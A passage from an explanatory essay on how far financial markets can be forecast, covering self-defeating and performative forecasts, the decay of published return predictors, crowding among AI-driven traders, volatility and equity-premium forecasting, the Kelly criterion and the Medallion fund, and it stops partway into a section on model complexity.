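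If only a few traders have the model, part of the rise remains. Suppose every 100,000 shares they buy raise the price by a dollar, and they all pay the resulting price. A lone trader who buys $q$ hundred thousand shares pays $100 + q$ dollars for each and gains $10 - q$ on each, for a total profit of $q(10-q)$ hundred thousand dollars, which is largest at $q = 5$. The trader stops there, with the price at 105, because buying more would add more to the total cost than the extra shares would be worth. If $n$ traders have the model and each chooses the best purchase given what the others buy, the price rises today by $10n/(n+1)$ dollars.

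| Traders with the model | Price today | Rise left for Friday | Profit per trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $105.00 | $5.00 | $2,500,000 |
| 4 | $108.00 | $2.00 | $400,000 |
| 9 | $109.00 | $1.00 | $100,000 |
| 99 | $109.90 | $0.10 | $1,000 |

The model is equally right about the share's value in every row. The profit depends on how many traders act on it.

### Can a public forecast be correct?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting, as then practised, was impossible in principle. *Morgenstern Dismissed Harvard's ABC Curves Saying Economic Forecasting Is Inherently Impossible* (2019) reproduces an account of this from Walter Friedman's history *Fortune Tellers*. Morgenstern wrote that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure", and compared the problem to Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty trying to outguess each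 other. If Moriarty acts on a public forecast of where Holmes will go, Holmes will go somewhere else.

Morgenstern and the mathematician John von Neumann returned to the example in their 1944 book on game theory, which suggests a solution. If Holmes and Moriarty choose at random, with probabilities that give neither a reason to change, a public forecast of those probabilities is correct. But it doesn't help Moriarty find Holmes or Holmes avoid Moriarty.

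The economists Grunberg and Modigliani gave a more general reply in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon gave a similar one for election polls the same year. Palacio-Vera sets out their reasoning in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (2023). Let $P$ be the published forecast and $R(P)$ the outcome after people react to it. A public forecast is correct when it is a fixed point, meaning $R(P) = P$.

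Suppose farmers decide how many potatoes to plant based on the price they expect. If they expect $P$ dollars a tonne, the harvest sells for $320 - 0.6P$ dollars a tonne. They currently expect 150, so the price will be 230. A forecast of 230 is correct if the forecaster keeps it private. If the forecaster publishes it and the farmers believe it, they plant more and the price is 182. A published forecast of 200 would be correct, because farmers who believe it plant an amount that sells for 200.

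Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed that there is a fixed point, where the forecast equals the outcome, if the outcome is bounded and depends continuously on the forecast, meaning that a small change in the forecast never causes a jump in the outcome. Suppose the forecast is for a single price that always lies between 0 and some maximum. If the forecast is 0, the outcome can't be lower, and if the forecast is the maximum, the outcome can't be higher. As the forecast rises from 0 to the maximum, it must therefore equal the outcome at some point.

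Finding the fixed point is harder, because the forecaster has to know how people will react, including how many will believe the forecast. If only half the farmers believe it and the rest still expect 150, the correct forecast is about 212 instead of 200. Palacio-Vera concludes that public forecasters may never discover the correct figure even if it exists. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

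Continuity can also fail, leaving no single correct forecast. Suppose that a government rescues any bank whose published probability of failure is above 50 per cent, and that a rescue cuts the actual probability from 70 per cent to 10. No published number is then correct. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that a forecaster can get around such jumps by choosing between forecasts at random. In the bank example, the forecaster could publish 50 per cent two thirds of the time and 50.1 per cent otherwise. Half of the banks would then fail, which matches the average forecast almost exactly. But 70 per cent of banks would fail after the first forecast and 10 per cent after the second, so the method passes only checks that treat 50 and 50.1 nearly alike.

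Forecasts can also make themselves true, as when depositors believe a forecast of a bank run and so cause one. In Palacio-Vera's model, some people do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a traffic jam, and some do the same, like depositors in a bank run. If everyone does what they expect others to do and believes the forecaster, a public forecast can be correct even though it would have been wrong if kept private.

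The 1954 reply therefore answers Morgenstern, but it offers little help to someone who wants to make money. As in the martingale proof, traders can all believe a forecast without acting on it only if the predicted rise just equals the reward for waiting and bearing risk.

### Stable and optimal forecasts

The machine-learning paper *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a forecast performative if it influences the outcome it forecasts. For instance, a bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes a cycle in which developers fit a model, use it and so change the distribution of the data the model is applied to.

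Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two goals for a model, stability and optimality. A model is stable if no other model would do better on the data that result from its use, so retraining on those data leaves it unchanged. A model is optimal if it has the lowest error when each model is tested on the data that result from its own use.

Suppose 70 per cent of a group of struggling firms would default if lenders were given a forecast of 50 per cent, and each percentage point added to the forecast raises the default rate by 0.2 points. A forecast of 70 per cent then leads to a default rate of 74 per cent. Retraining on that outcome raises the forecast to 74, which leads to a rate of 74.8, and repeated retraining settles at the stable forecast of 75, where forecast and outcome agree. The expected squared error there is 0.1875. The optimal forecast, about 83 per cent, leads to a default rate of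 only 77 per cent, so it is wrong on average, yet its expected squared error is lower, at 0.183. Part of its accuracy comes from pushing more firms into default, which makes the outcomes less uncertain.

Some stable forecasts are very inaccurate. In an example from Perdomo (2025), a forecast of 50 per cent or less makes an event one percentage point more likely than stated, and a higher forecast makes it one point less likely. Switching at random between 50 per cent and slightly above it passes every smooth test, but its squared error is 0.25, the worst possible in the example. A forecast of zero would have an error of 0.01, because the event would then have only a 1 per cent chance of happening. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) likewise found that retraining can settle on the forecast with the highest error.

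In markets, trading on a forecast usually reduces the move it predicts. Suppose a signal points to a rise of 1 per cent, and the model's users together remove half of whatever rise it forecasts. The model forecasts 1 and the rise is 0.5. After retraining, it forecasts 0.5 and the rise is 0.75. The next rise is 0.625, and the values approach two thirds. If the users remove $k$ times the forecast, the stable forecast is $1/(1+k)$. However, if $k$ is 1.5, the successive forecasts are 1, −0.5, 1.75 and about −1.6, and the swings keep growing. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss function is suitably curved and smooth and the data do not respond too strongly to the model. Updating the model only part of the way each time would damp the swings.

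### What happened to published predictors

Academic journals provide a test of self-defeating forecasts because they publish patterns that would have earned money in the past. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff examined 97 predictors of share returns from 80 studies, with data up to 2013. For each predictor, they bought the fifth of shares that it ranked highest and sold short the fifth that it ranked lowest. They compared returns over three periods: the years the original study covered, the gap between the end of its data and its publication (56 months on average), and the time since publication.

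The average portfolio earned 0.582 per cent a month in the original samples, 0.402 per cent after the sample ended and 0.264 per cent after publication. In a regression that compares each predictor with its own past, returns were 26 per cent lower out of sample and 58 per cent lower after publication.

Three explanations of the original returns imply different patterns of decline. If researchers searched until they found a pattern that arose by chance, the return should vanish as soon as the sample ends, even before publication. If the return was compensation for risk, publication should not change it. If it came from mispricing, it should shrink when readers start to trade on it. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26 per cent decline as the most that data mining can explain, since some traders probably knew of the results before publication. They attribute at least the remaining 32 points of decline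 to trading by people who learned of the predictor. Trading volume in the affected shares rose after publication, and returns fell more for predictors that were cheap to trade on, which fits the mispricing explanation.

Later studies agree that returns fall but not on how much. *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (2022) found that 74 per cent of the return persisted in the first three years after the original samples, and that returns declined by roughly half further out. *Why and how systematic strategies decay* (2021) replicated 72 predictors and found that their return per unit of risk fell by about half after publication. *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (2022) reports a decline of 42 per cent across all months after the sample ends, both before and after publication. Averaging McLean and Pontiff's two figures, weighted by the length of each period, gives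 a decline of about 50 per cent, so the gap is smaller than comparing 42 with their 58 suggests.

The dispute matters more for explaining why returns decline. For predictors that the original researchers did not attribute to risk, *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* implies that returns fell by 24 per cent before publication and by a further 15 percentage points afterwards, less than half of McLean and Pontiff's estimate of the effect of trading. It also found that returns supposedly earned for bearing risk fell by 79 per cent after publication, though the difference from other predictors was only marginally significant. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that publicity does not reduce fair rewards for risk.

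All these estimates leave a substantial return on paper, and McLean and Pontiff reject the hypothesis that it disappears entirely. They also cite a 2001 study which found that the returns to momentum, the strategy Maymin used as evidence, increased after the publication of a well-known 1993 paper on it. Publication weakens a forecast on average, but costs and risks can stop traders from eliminating the remaining return.

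### Markets that adapt

In 2004 Andrew Lo, who had co-written the tests that rejected the random walk, proposed the adaptive-markets hypothesis. It compares pension funds, hedge funds, dealers and private investors to species competing for food. How much information prices reflect depends on the number and nature of the competitors and the conditions they face. Many traders compete over US Treasury notes, so that market should be highly efficient. Mispricing should be easier to find among Italian Renaissance paintings, because fewer traders compete over them.

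In the example of the known rise, suppose that running the model costs each trader 400,000 dollars, so that four traders break even. If losses elsewhere force two of them to close, the rise left for Friday grows from 2 dollars to 3.33, and each remaining trader earns 1.1 million dollars before costs. This opportunity lasts until new traders arrive. In a market that was always efficient, they would arrive at once and nobody would see the larger rise.

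In Lo's view, therefore, predictability will come and go, a strategy that stopped working may work again, and the relation between risk and reward will shift as the mix of investors changes. For example, betting on whether announced takeovers would go through became unprofitable after merger activity fell in 2001, then became profitable again when mergers recovered. Strict efficiency allows returns to be predictable because the reward for risk changes, but not because traders are missing opportunities for profit.

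But almost any history of rising and falling profits fits the hypothesis after the fact. To test it, a researcher would have to choose a market and say beforehand which change in the number or type of traders should make it easier to forecast.

### When many traders use similar models

Data from before anyone traded on a forecast cannot show how much of the forecast return that trading will remove. *Algometrics* (Schmitt, 2026) proves this for a model in which the return equals a signal, plus a coefficient times the amount traded on the forecast, plus noise. In such data the amount traded is always zero, so every value of the coefficient fits equally well, however much data there is. A trader can estimate the coefficient by varying the size of some trades at random.

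Schmitt also shows that wide adoption can reverse a ranking of models. In one example, one model forecasts the full signal and a cautious one forecasts a quarter of it. Their expected squared errors on historical data are 0.25 for the full model and 0.81 for the cautious one. If each model's users remove as much return as it forecasts, the errors become 1.25 and 0.5. The cautious model has the lower error once users remove more than 60 per cent of what their model forecasts. Schmitt proves these results for a simplified market and uses no trading data. The results also imply that a historical test can be a fair guide for someone whose trades are too small to affect returns.

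Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, model how fast a profitable pattern disappears. Its half-life, the time in which its return falls by half, is

$$h = \frac{\ln 2}{\theta + \delta},$$

where $\theta$ is the rate at which it would fade anyway and $\delta$ is the extra rate due to traders using AI. With $\theta = 0.012$ a month and no AI, the half-life is 58 months. If 70 per cent of institutions use AI and their signals are fairly similar, it is about 18 months. If every institution uses AI, the return above the fair reward for risk is zero after costs. These numbers come from assumed parameters and calibrated simulations, so they illustrate the mechanism and do not measure how long patterns last in real markets.

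Similar models may also create new patterns. If many of them wrongly value a share at 110 dollars, the resulting purchases can raise its price to 110, and the price will fall back when the error comes to light. A trader who recognised the shared mistake could forecast the fall. Crowded selling can likewise push a price below its value, after which it can recover. In August 2007, many quantitative funds had to sell similar holdings at the same time and suffered extreme losses. *Penalize the Common Trade* (2026) points out that this can happen even when firms use different software, because different models given similar data can place the same orders.

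Experiments with language models suggest that the opposite error is also possible, since a varied set of models can produce a less varied set of orders. In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026) simulated markets with five agents from each of three open-weight model families. When they replaced a factual announcement of layoffs with an explanatory one, the Mistral agents' share of orders rose from 17.5 to 57.4 per cent. Across the 30 pairs of markets, orders shifted from 54 net sales to 55 net purchases.

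In a second study, Li and Bandyopadhyay kept the facts identical and added one favourable and one unfavourable comment. This shifted an average of 21 per cent of the trading decisions from one family to another, and 14 per cent in a repeat with different wording. Someone who knew how each family responds to wording might forecast some of the orders, but the same families gained under both wordings in only three of the six events. The models were small, and the study did not estimate any effect on the accuracy of prices.

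Evidence conflicts on whether AI traders will behave alike. One 2026 study found that the decisions of more capable models are more strongly correlated with one another. In a 2025 replication of a classic herding experiment, language models copied others less than human professionals had.

In *The Algorithmic Market Hypothesis*, Simonian (2026) expects widespread AI to help markets absorb information faster, but also to create false signals and new inefficiencies through shared errors and analysis that is easy to produce. The other 2026 papers are consistent with this. The evidence that wide use removes predictability is stronger, because the published predictors weakened in real markets. The case that AI creates new kinds of predictability rests on theory, simulations and a few earlier crises.

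A model can therefore earn much less when everyone has it than when only one trader does, even if its forecasting skill is the same. In Meng and Chen's formula, a pattern that fades at 0.012 a month earns about 83 times its first month's return over its whole life. At the faster rate that comes with widespread AI, it earns 26 times that return. *Why and how systematic strategies decay* similarly predicts that decay will be less of a problem for investors whose own ideas leak out slowly than for those who trade on published research.

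But a firm can't preserve its advantage just by keeping its model secret. If nine firms secretly train models on the same data and reach the same forecast, each earns what it would have earned if they had all shared one model. To keep the profit a lone trader would make, a firm needs information or an inference that the others lack, and it has to trade before they catch up.

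## Which features of markets can be forecast, and what a small edge is worth

Trading makes it harder to forecast whether a price will rise, but not how far it will move. If you expect a large move but don't know its direction, you have no reason to buy or sell the share. You could instead buy two options, one that pays if the share rises far enough and one that pays if it falls far enough. Buying them raises their prices but does little to reduce the share's movements. Volatility, the size of price movements regardless of direction, can therefore stay forecastable even in an efficient market, as long as option prices reflect the forecast.

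### The size of price moves

In 1963 the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot observed that "large changes tend to be followed by large changes, of either sign", a remark that Pollok (2025) quotes in *Predicting Realized Variance Out of Sample*. The standard model of this clustering is GARCH, which Tim Bollerslev introduced in 1986. It describes the return on day $t$ by

$$r_t = \sigma_t z_t, \qquad \sigma_t^2 = \omega + \alpha r_{t-1}^2 + \beta \sigma_{t-1}^2,$$

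where $z_t$ is a random shock with mean zero and variance 1, independent of the past. Each day's variance is a constant plus a share of the previous day's squared return and a share of the previous day's variance.

*Answering the Skeptics* (Andersen and Bollerslev, 1998) fitted the model to daily changes in the exchange rate between the German mark and the dollar from 1987 to 1992. With returns in per cent, $\omega$ was 0.022, $\alpha$ was 0.068 and $\beta$ was 0.898. The long-run variance is $0.022/(1 - 0.068 - 0.898) = 0.65$, so a typical daily move is about 0.8 per cent. If the rate moves by 2 per cent on a day when the variance is at its long-run level, the next day's variance is $0.022 + 0.068 \times 4 + 0.898 \times 0.65 = 0.88$, and the typical move rises to 0.94 per cent. The extra variance shrinks by 3.4 per cent a day, so half of it remains after 20 days.

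Economists had doubted such models because their forecasts seemed poor. Over the following year, the forecasts explained only 4.7 per cent of the variance of squared daily returns for the mark and 2.5 per cent for the yen. Andersen and Bollerslev showed that these figures were low because squared returns are a noisy measure of volatility. A squared return is $\sigma_t^2 z_t^2$, and $z_t^2$ varies so much that even forecasts from the true GARCH model for the mark would explain only about 6 per cent of the variance. Andersen and Bollerslev then measured each day's volatility by adding up 288 squared five-minute returns. The sum is called realised volatility, and the same forecasts explained 47.9 per cent of its variance for the mark and 39.2 per cent for the yen.

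Measuring returns more often does not give a more precise estimate of the average return, because five-minute returns add up to the day's return and so contain no more information about the average. Only a longer period of data makes the estimate more precise. If a share index has a volatility of 16 per cent a year, its measured average return still has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points after a century.

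Later models forecast realised volatility directly. The usual benchmark, HAR, is a linear regression on average volatility over the past day, week and month. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (Brini, 2026) compared 17 models on 40 US shares, five currency pairs and five futures contracts. A version of HAR that uses logarithms explained 52 per cent of the variance of the next day's volatility, 29 per cent five trading days ahead and 6 per cent 22 trading days ahead. These figures somewhat overstate the forecasts' accuracy because they come from regressions of the outcomes on the forecasts, which correct any constant bias or exaggeration before scoring. At 22 days, the regression halved the forecasts' variation around their average.

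Nine of the models were neural networks trained on many kinds of time series, with no further training on volatility. Six of them did not beat logarithmic HAR at any lead time. Only the smallest, with fewer than a million parameters, beat it at all three lead times, and its error was 1.1 to 1.6 per cent lower. Before trading costs, that advantage was worth at most about 2 basis points (hundredths of a per cent) of wealth a year to an investor who aims for constant volatility. A perfect one-day forecast would have been worth about 46 basis points.

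Better results may depend on more information, since these networks were given only one asset's past volatility at a time. *A machine learning approach to volatility forecasting* (2026) found that random forests and neural networks improved significantly on HAR when they had many predictors. The size of the gain also depends on the benchmark. In *The "Rough" HAR Model* (2026), a model that treats volatility as very jagged forecast Apple's volatility one day ahead with 19 per cent less squared error than plain HAR, but only 6 per cent less than logarithmic HAR.

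Pollok also found the benchmarks hard to beat in data on S&P 500 companies from 1993 to 2019. Even so, slightly better forecasts led to economically significant gains in simulated option portfolios. Option prices may therefore not fully reflect the available forecasts, but part of the gain could be a reward for bearing volatility risk.

### From size to direction

As in the earlier example of calm and turbulent months, a GARCH forecast of $\sigma_t$ does not help to predict direction, because the expected return in the model is always zero. Real shares rise on average, so volatility does affect the odds slightly. Suppose that the expected daily return is 0.04 per cent and returns follow a normal distribution. The share then rises on 51.6 per cent of days when volatility is 1 per cent, and on 50.8 per cent of days when it is 2 per cent. But the best guess is "up" in both cases, so knowing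 the volatility does not make forecasts of direction more accurate. Pollok notes that returns and volatility are negatively correlated. To the extent that volatility rises after a fall, the direction of past returns helps to forecast the size of later ones, but that does not mean that volatility helps to forecast direction.

The direction of a price is easier to forecast a few seconds ahead than over longer periods. An exchange's order book lists the buy and sell orders waiting to trade. Suppose buyers are bidding for 900 shares at $100.00 and sellers are offering 100 shares at $100.01. A few purchases would use up the shares on offer, so the next price change will probably be a rise.

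A trader can lose money on this forecast even if it is right 80 per cent of the time. Suppose the trader can buy at 100.01 and sell at 100.00. If both prices rise by a cent after the trader buys, selling at 100.01 brings no gain. If both fall by a cent, the trader sells at 99.99 and loses two cents. The forecast is still useful to someone who has to trade anyway and can choose when, or to a dealer who earns the gap between the two prices, called the bid-ask spread. The signal mostly disappears over a whole day, and Brini describes daily returns as close to white noise, a series whose values are uncorrelated with one another.

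### Returns over months and years

The best-known predictors of returns over longer periods are valuation ratios, which compare share prices with dividends, profits or the accounting value of companies. In a steady state, the dividend-price ratio equals the return minus the growth rate of dividends. If shares pay dividends of 4 per cent of their price and those dividends grow by 2 per cent a year, the return is 6 per cent. A low price relative to dividends therefore implies high future returns, unless it reflects slow dividend growth.

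In the 1980s several studies found that high valuation ratios tended to precede high returns, and that the pattern was stronger over longer periods. A slow-moving predictor should produce this pattern, because if it points the same way for months, the predictable part of the return grows in proportion to the number of months, while the noise grows only with the square root. An $R^2$ of 0.5 per cent over one month then becomes about 6 per cent over a year. However, longer periods mean fewer independent observations, and a century contains only ten separate decades.

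In their working paper *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, Amit Goyal and Ivo Welch tested whether an investor could have used such predictors at the time. They found that none would have helped out of sample, and that the historical average return was almost always the better forecast. Valuation ratios did especially badly in the late 1990s, when they predicted very low returns that did not come until the early 2000s.

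Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, replied that no sensible investor would have used the regressions so mechanically. In the early 1930s, profits were very high relative to share prices. But a regression on the short record available gave the ratio the wrong sign, so it forecast that shares would do worse than safe assets. Campbell and Thompson set a coefficient to zero whenever it had the wrong sign, and a forecast to zero whenever it was negative. These restrictions almost always improved the forecasts. With them, all four valuation ratios and three interest-rate variables had an out-of-sample $R^2$ of at least 2 per cent for annual returns.

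Campbell and Thompson got even better results by letting theory fix the coefficient as well, which avoids the error of estimating it. Their forecast is the dividend yield plus the product of the share of profits that companies keep and the return they earn on their capital. With a yield of 2 per cent, half of profits kept and a return on capital of 8 per cent, the forecast is $2 + 0.5 \times 8 = 6$ per cent. The results may still reflect some hindsight, because Campbell and Thompson had the whole record when they chose the restrictions.

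More recent data support the sceptics. *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Goyal, Welch and Zafirov, 2024) retested the original 17 variables and 29 newer ones on data to the end of 2021. More than a third of the newer variables were no longer significant even on the data used to fit them, and half of the rest did poorly out of sample. A few still worked reasonably well.

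An earlier draft by Goyal, Welch and Zafirov, *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, reports scores on data to 2020. The monthly out-of-sample $R^2$ was −0.12 per cent for the dividend-price ratio and −1.24 per cent for the earnings-price ratio, although the earnings-price ratio had beaten the historical average in Campbell and Thompson's data to 2005. One of the few positive scores, 0.74 per cent, was for a predictor based on how many shares investors have sold short, which Rapach, Ringgenberg and Zhou proposed in 2016.

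Estimation error alone could explain scores slightly below zero. With 20 years of monthly returns, estimating a single coefficient adds about 0.42 per cent to the squared error, which cancels most of the gain from a population $R^2$ of 0.5 per cent. That $R^2$ corresponds to a correlation of about 0.07, which takes about 800 months, or 67 years, of data to be two standard errors from zero. An investor could therefore have learned little from past returns alone about whether valuation ratios carry a signal.

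### Exchange rates

In 1983 the economists Richard Meese and Kenneth Rogoff compared the leading economic models of exchange rates with a forecast of no change. None of the models was reliably more accurate up to a year ahead, even though Meese and Rogoff gave them the actual later values of variables such as interest rates and money supplies.

Moosa and Burns (2015), in *Demystifying the Meese–Rogoff Puzzle*, argue that exchange-rate models fail to beat a forecast of no change only if one judges forecasts by the size of their errors. Suppose a currency moves up or down by 1 per cent each month, and a model forecasts moves of 3 per cent and gets the direction right 60 per cent of the time. Its mean squared error is $0.6 \times 4 + 0.4 \times 16 = 8.8$, against 1 for no change, although a trader could profit from its forecasts of direction. But this doesn't resolve the puzzle, because if the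 model's skill is real, shrinking its forecasts to 0.2 per cent reduces the error to 0.96, which beats no change. Models that repeatedly fail to beat no change after such shrinking probably have little skill in direction either.

A flawed benchmark can also make a model look better than it is. Many studies forecast the average exchange rate over a month and use the previous month's average as the no-change forecast. If daily rates follow a random walk, the last daily rate of the month is a better forecast, with a little over half the squared error. A model that beats the previous month's average may therefore have no skill beyond using recent prices. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Forecasts of Period-average Exchange Rates* (2025) stresses this bias and tests forecasts of monthly averages using the data available at the time and the traditional random-walk benchmark.

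Some recent models beat the random walk over longer periods. Bakker (2024), in *A Hybrid Model of Exchange Rate Dynamics*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, splits an exchange rate into a trend that wanders unpredictably and a gap between the rate and that trend, which tends to close. In data for nine countries from 2000 to 2024, the model consistently forecast better than assuming no change, and its accuracy peaked at intermediate lead times. This is plausible because little of the gap closes within a month, and over many years the unpredictable trend dominates. But 24 years contain only eight separate three-year periods, and currencies often move together against the dollar, so the nine countries provide less evidence than nine independent cases would.

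*AI and Exchange Rate Forecasting* used ChatGPT and DeepSeek to judge the strength of currencies from economic data releases. Buying the currencies rated strong and selling those rated weak gave an annual Sharpe ratio (return above that of a safe asset, divided by volatility) of more than 0.7. This is weaker evidence of predictability if the models' training data covered the period they were forecasting.

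### What a small edge is worth

A monthly $R^2$ of 0.5 per cent corresponds to a correlation of $\sqrt{0.005}$, or about 0.07, between forecast and outcome. If both follow normal distributions, the forecast correctly says whether the return will be above or below average with probability

$$\frac12 + \frac{\arcsin 0.07}{\pi} \approx 52.3 \text{ per cent}.$$

Campbell and Thompson show that even so weak a forecast can be valuable. Consider an investor who divides money between shares and a safe asset, and holds more shares when their expected return is higher or their variance lower. Let $S$ be the monthly Sharpe ratio of shares. Without the forecast, the investor's average return above the safe rate is proportional to $S^2$. With it, the average is proportional to $(S^2 + R^2)/(1 - R^2)$, because the investor holds more shares in the months when they have more to offer. The proportional gain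 is

$$\frac{R^2}{1-R^2} \cdot \frac{1+S^2}{S^2}.$$

The squared monthly Sharpe ratio for US shares has been about 0.012 over the long run. At that value, an $R^2$ of 0.5 per cent gives $0.00503 \times 84.3$, or about 42 per cent more return.

The investor also takes more risk to earn this, because the portfolio's average variance rises by 42 per cent as well. Return per unit of volatility therefore rises by only about 19 per cent. The formula assumes that the investor knows the true rule, pays no trading costs and can borrow freely to hold more shares. The first assumption matters a lot, as the negative out-of-sample scores show.

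The number of bets matters as much as the accuracy of each one. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, considered a gambler who wins each even-money bet with probability $q$ and stakes a fraction $\ell$ of the current capital every time. In the long run, the capital grows per bet at the rate

$$G = q\ln(1+\ell) + (1-q)\ln(1-\ell),$$

which is largest when $\ell = 2q - 1$. Someone who is right 51 per cent of the time should stake 2 per cent, and $G$ is then about 0.0002. If one uses logarithms to base two, as Kelly did, the growth rate is 0.00029, which is exactly the number of bits by which the gambler's information reduces uncertainty about the outcome.

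At this rate it takes about 3,500 bets to double the money. That is almost 290 years at one bet a month, about 14 years at one every trading day, and seven weeks at a hundred every trading day.

A gambler who is right 51 per cent of the time but believes the figure is 52 per cent will stake 4 per cent of capital instead of 2, which cuts the growth rate to almost exactly zero. Betting everything every time gives the highest expected capital after any number of bets, but Kelly points out that a gambler who keeps betting this way will certainly go broke.

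Costs can also remove a small edge. If a share moves by 1 per cent a day, a trader who calls the direction correctly 51 per cent of the time earns an average of 2 basis points per trade before costs. Buying and selling costs about one bid-ask spread, and in Brini's data the typical spread on large US shares ranged from 0.7 to 9.9 basis points. The same forecasting skill could therefore be profitable in some shares but not others.

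Additional bets also reduce risk less when they tend to win and lose together. Suppose a fund holds 1,000 equal positions, each gaining or losing 1 per cent a day, and correctly predicts the direction of 51 per cent of them. Before costs, it earns about 5 per cent a year. If the positions are independent, the yearly return has a standard deviation of only 0.5 percentage points. If the fund borrows enough to make every position ten times as large, it earns 50 per cent before interest, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and essentially never has a losing year. But if every pair of positions has a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation with the same borrowing rises to about 17 points.

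### The Medallion fund

Medallion, a real fund run by the mathematician James Simons's firm, Renaissance Technologies, has a record like the one in this example. According to Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims*, it returned an average of 66 per cent a year before fees from 1988 to 2018 and had no losing year before fees. The figures became public in a 2019 book by the journalist Gregory Zuckerman. *The Greatest Fund Ever?* (Duprey, 2026) puts the return at about 40 per cent after a management fee of 5 per cent and a 44 per cent share of profits.

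Luck is a poor explanation for the Medallion Fund's record. An ordinary fund that makes money in 70 per cent of years has about a 1 in 63,000 chance of making money 31 years in a row. One of many thousands of funds might manage that, but not with average returns of 66 per cent. According to Institutional Investor's *The Medallion Fund Skepticism and a Failure to Comprehend*, the finance professor Bradford Cornell wrote that he had never seen anything close in more than forty years of reading about investment anomalies, including results inflated by data mining.

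Forecasting the whole market could not have produced the record either. In *Proof of Superior Investment Expertise?*, a summary of Cornell's analysis, LeCompte gives Medallion's compound return as 63.3 per cent a year, after trading costs but before fees, against 39.8 per cent for perfect market timing. The fund held thousands of short-term positions, betting on both rises and falls. The 7 Circles' *Renaissance* quotes Zuckerman, who also stresses that the fund could borrow cheaply because its returns were so consistent. Borrowing against consistent returns fits Kelly's arithmetic. The record doesn't require accurate forecasts of any single price, since the forecasts in the example above explain only 0.04 per cent of the variance of each share's return.

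Medallion exploited at least some patterns that its rivals had not found. It gained more than 50 per cent in the first three quarters of 2007, according to a Bloomberg profile, while a competing Goldman Sachs fund that also relied on computer models fell by more than 25 per cent.

Such a strategy can absorb only a limited amount of money, because larger trades move prices further against the trader. PWL Capital (2020) cites Cornell's calculation that 100 dollars invested in Medallion in 1988 would have become 398.7 million by 2018, but this assumes that all profits stayed in the fund. Medallion had about 6 billion dollars in July 2007. Ten more years at 63.3 per cent a year would have turned that into about 800 billion, but Renaissance capped the fund.

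The firm's larger funds, which outsiders could buy, have done less well. In 2016 two of them returned 21.5 and 10.7 per cent after fees, against 25 per cent for Medallion, according to Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020). With the fees Duprey gives, Medallion's 25 per cent implies about 50 per cent before fees, so the gap in returns was much wider before fees than after. The funds may also differ in ways other than size, so size may not explain the whole gap.

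Medallion's returns are strong evidence against the claim that nobody can profit from patterns in prices. They are compatible with the weaker version of market efficiency in which research earns a return, though Medallion's return has been extraordinary for a very long time. Simons refused to explain the method (Fortune, 2024), and Renaissance's employees are legally bound to secrecy. The secrecy probably helped the patterns survive, since published predictors tend to weaken. Because of it, outsiders also can't tell how much of the return came from better forecasts and how much from cheaper trading and borrowing, or how predictable any of the prices were.

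## Are stock returns mostly noise, or structure that models have not learned?

Anyone outside Renaissance has to judge how predictable share prices are from public data, and most published forecasts of the whole market score below zero on those data. These scores don't prove that there was nothing to forecast, because the record is too short to tell a weak pattern from no pattern.

The 67 years of data that it takes to detect a predictor with a monthly $R^2$ of 0.5 per cent follow from a short calculation. A correlation estimated from $T$ months has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt T$, so the true correlation, $\sqrt{R^2}$, is two standard errors from zero when

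$$T = \frac{4}{R^2} = \frac{4}{0.005} = 800 \text{ months}.$$

Even then, the estimate has only a 50% chance of exceeding two standard errors. For an 80% chance of clearing that threshold, a researcher needs about 1,600 months of data, or 134 years, but the standard US data begin in the 1920s.

Testing several predictors makes the wait longer. Goyal and colleagues tested 46. If 46 predictors were all useless and unrelated, the chance that at least one passed would be about 90 per cent. Keeping that chance to 5 per cent requires a threshold of about 3.3 standard errors, and the predictor in the example would need about 180 years to reach it.

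Measuring returns more often doesn't make predictability easier to detect if the predictor changes slowly. A month has about 21 trading days, and a dividend-price ratio that hardly moves in that time explains only about 1/21 as much of the variance of a daily return as of a monthly one. Switching from monthly to daily data gives a researcher about 21 times as many observations, but detecting the relationship also takes about 21 times as many.

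Forecasting many shares at once helps because there are thousands of returns to learn from each month instead of one, although shares tend to move together, so the returns are not independent. In a 2020 paper, Shihao Gu, Bryan Kelly and Dacheng Xiu compared machine-learning methods on individual US shares, using more than 900 predictors. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, a linear regression on all the predictors overfitted so badly that its out-of-sample $R^2$ was negative. Penalising large coefficients raised the monthly $R^2$ to about 0.26 per cent. Decision trees and neural networks, which can represent interactions between predictors, reached 0.33 to 0.40 per cent.

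### Twelve thousand coefficients from twelve months

Kelly then made a bolder claim about the market as a whole, where models have only one return per month to learn from. A classic textbook by George Box and Gwilym Jenkins advises forecasters to use "the smallest possible number of parameters for adequate representations". In *The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022) quote this rule and reject the belief that models with vast numbers of parameters are bound to fail on new data. In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (2024), they argue from theory that simple models "severely understate return predictability" compared with models that have more parameters than observations.

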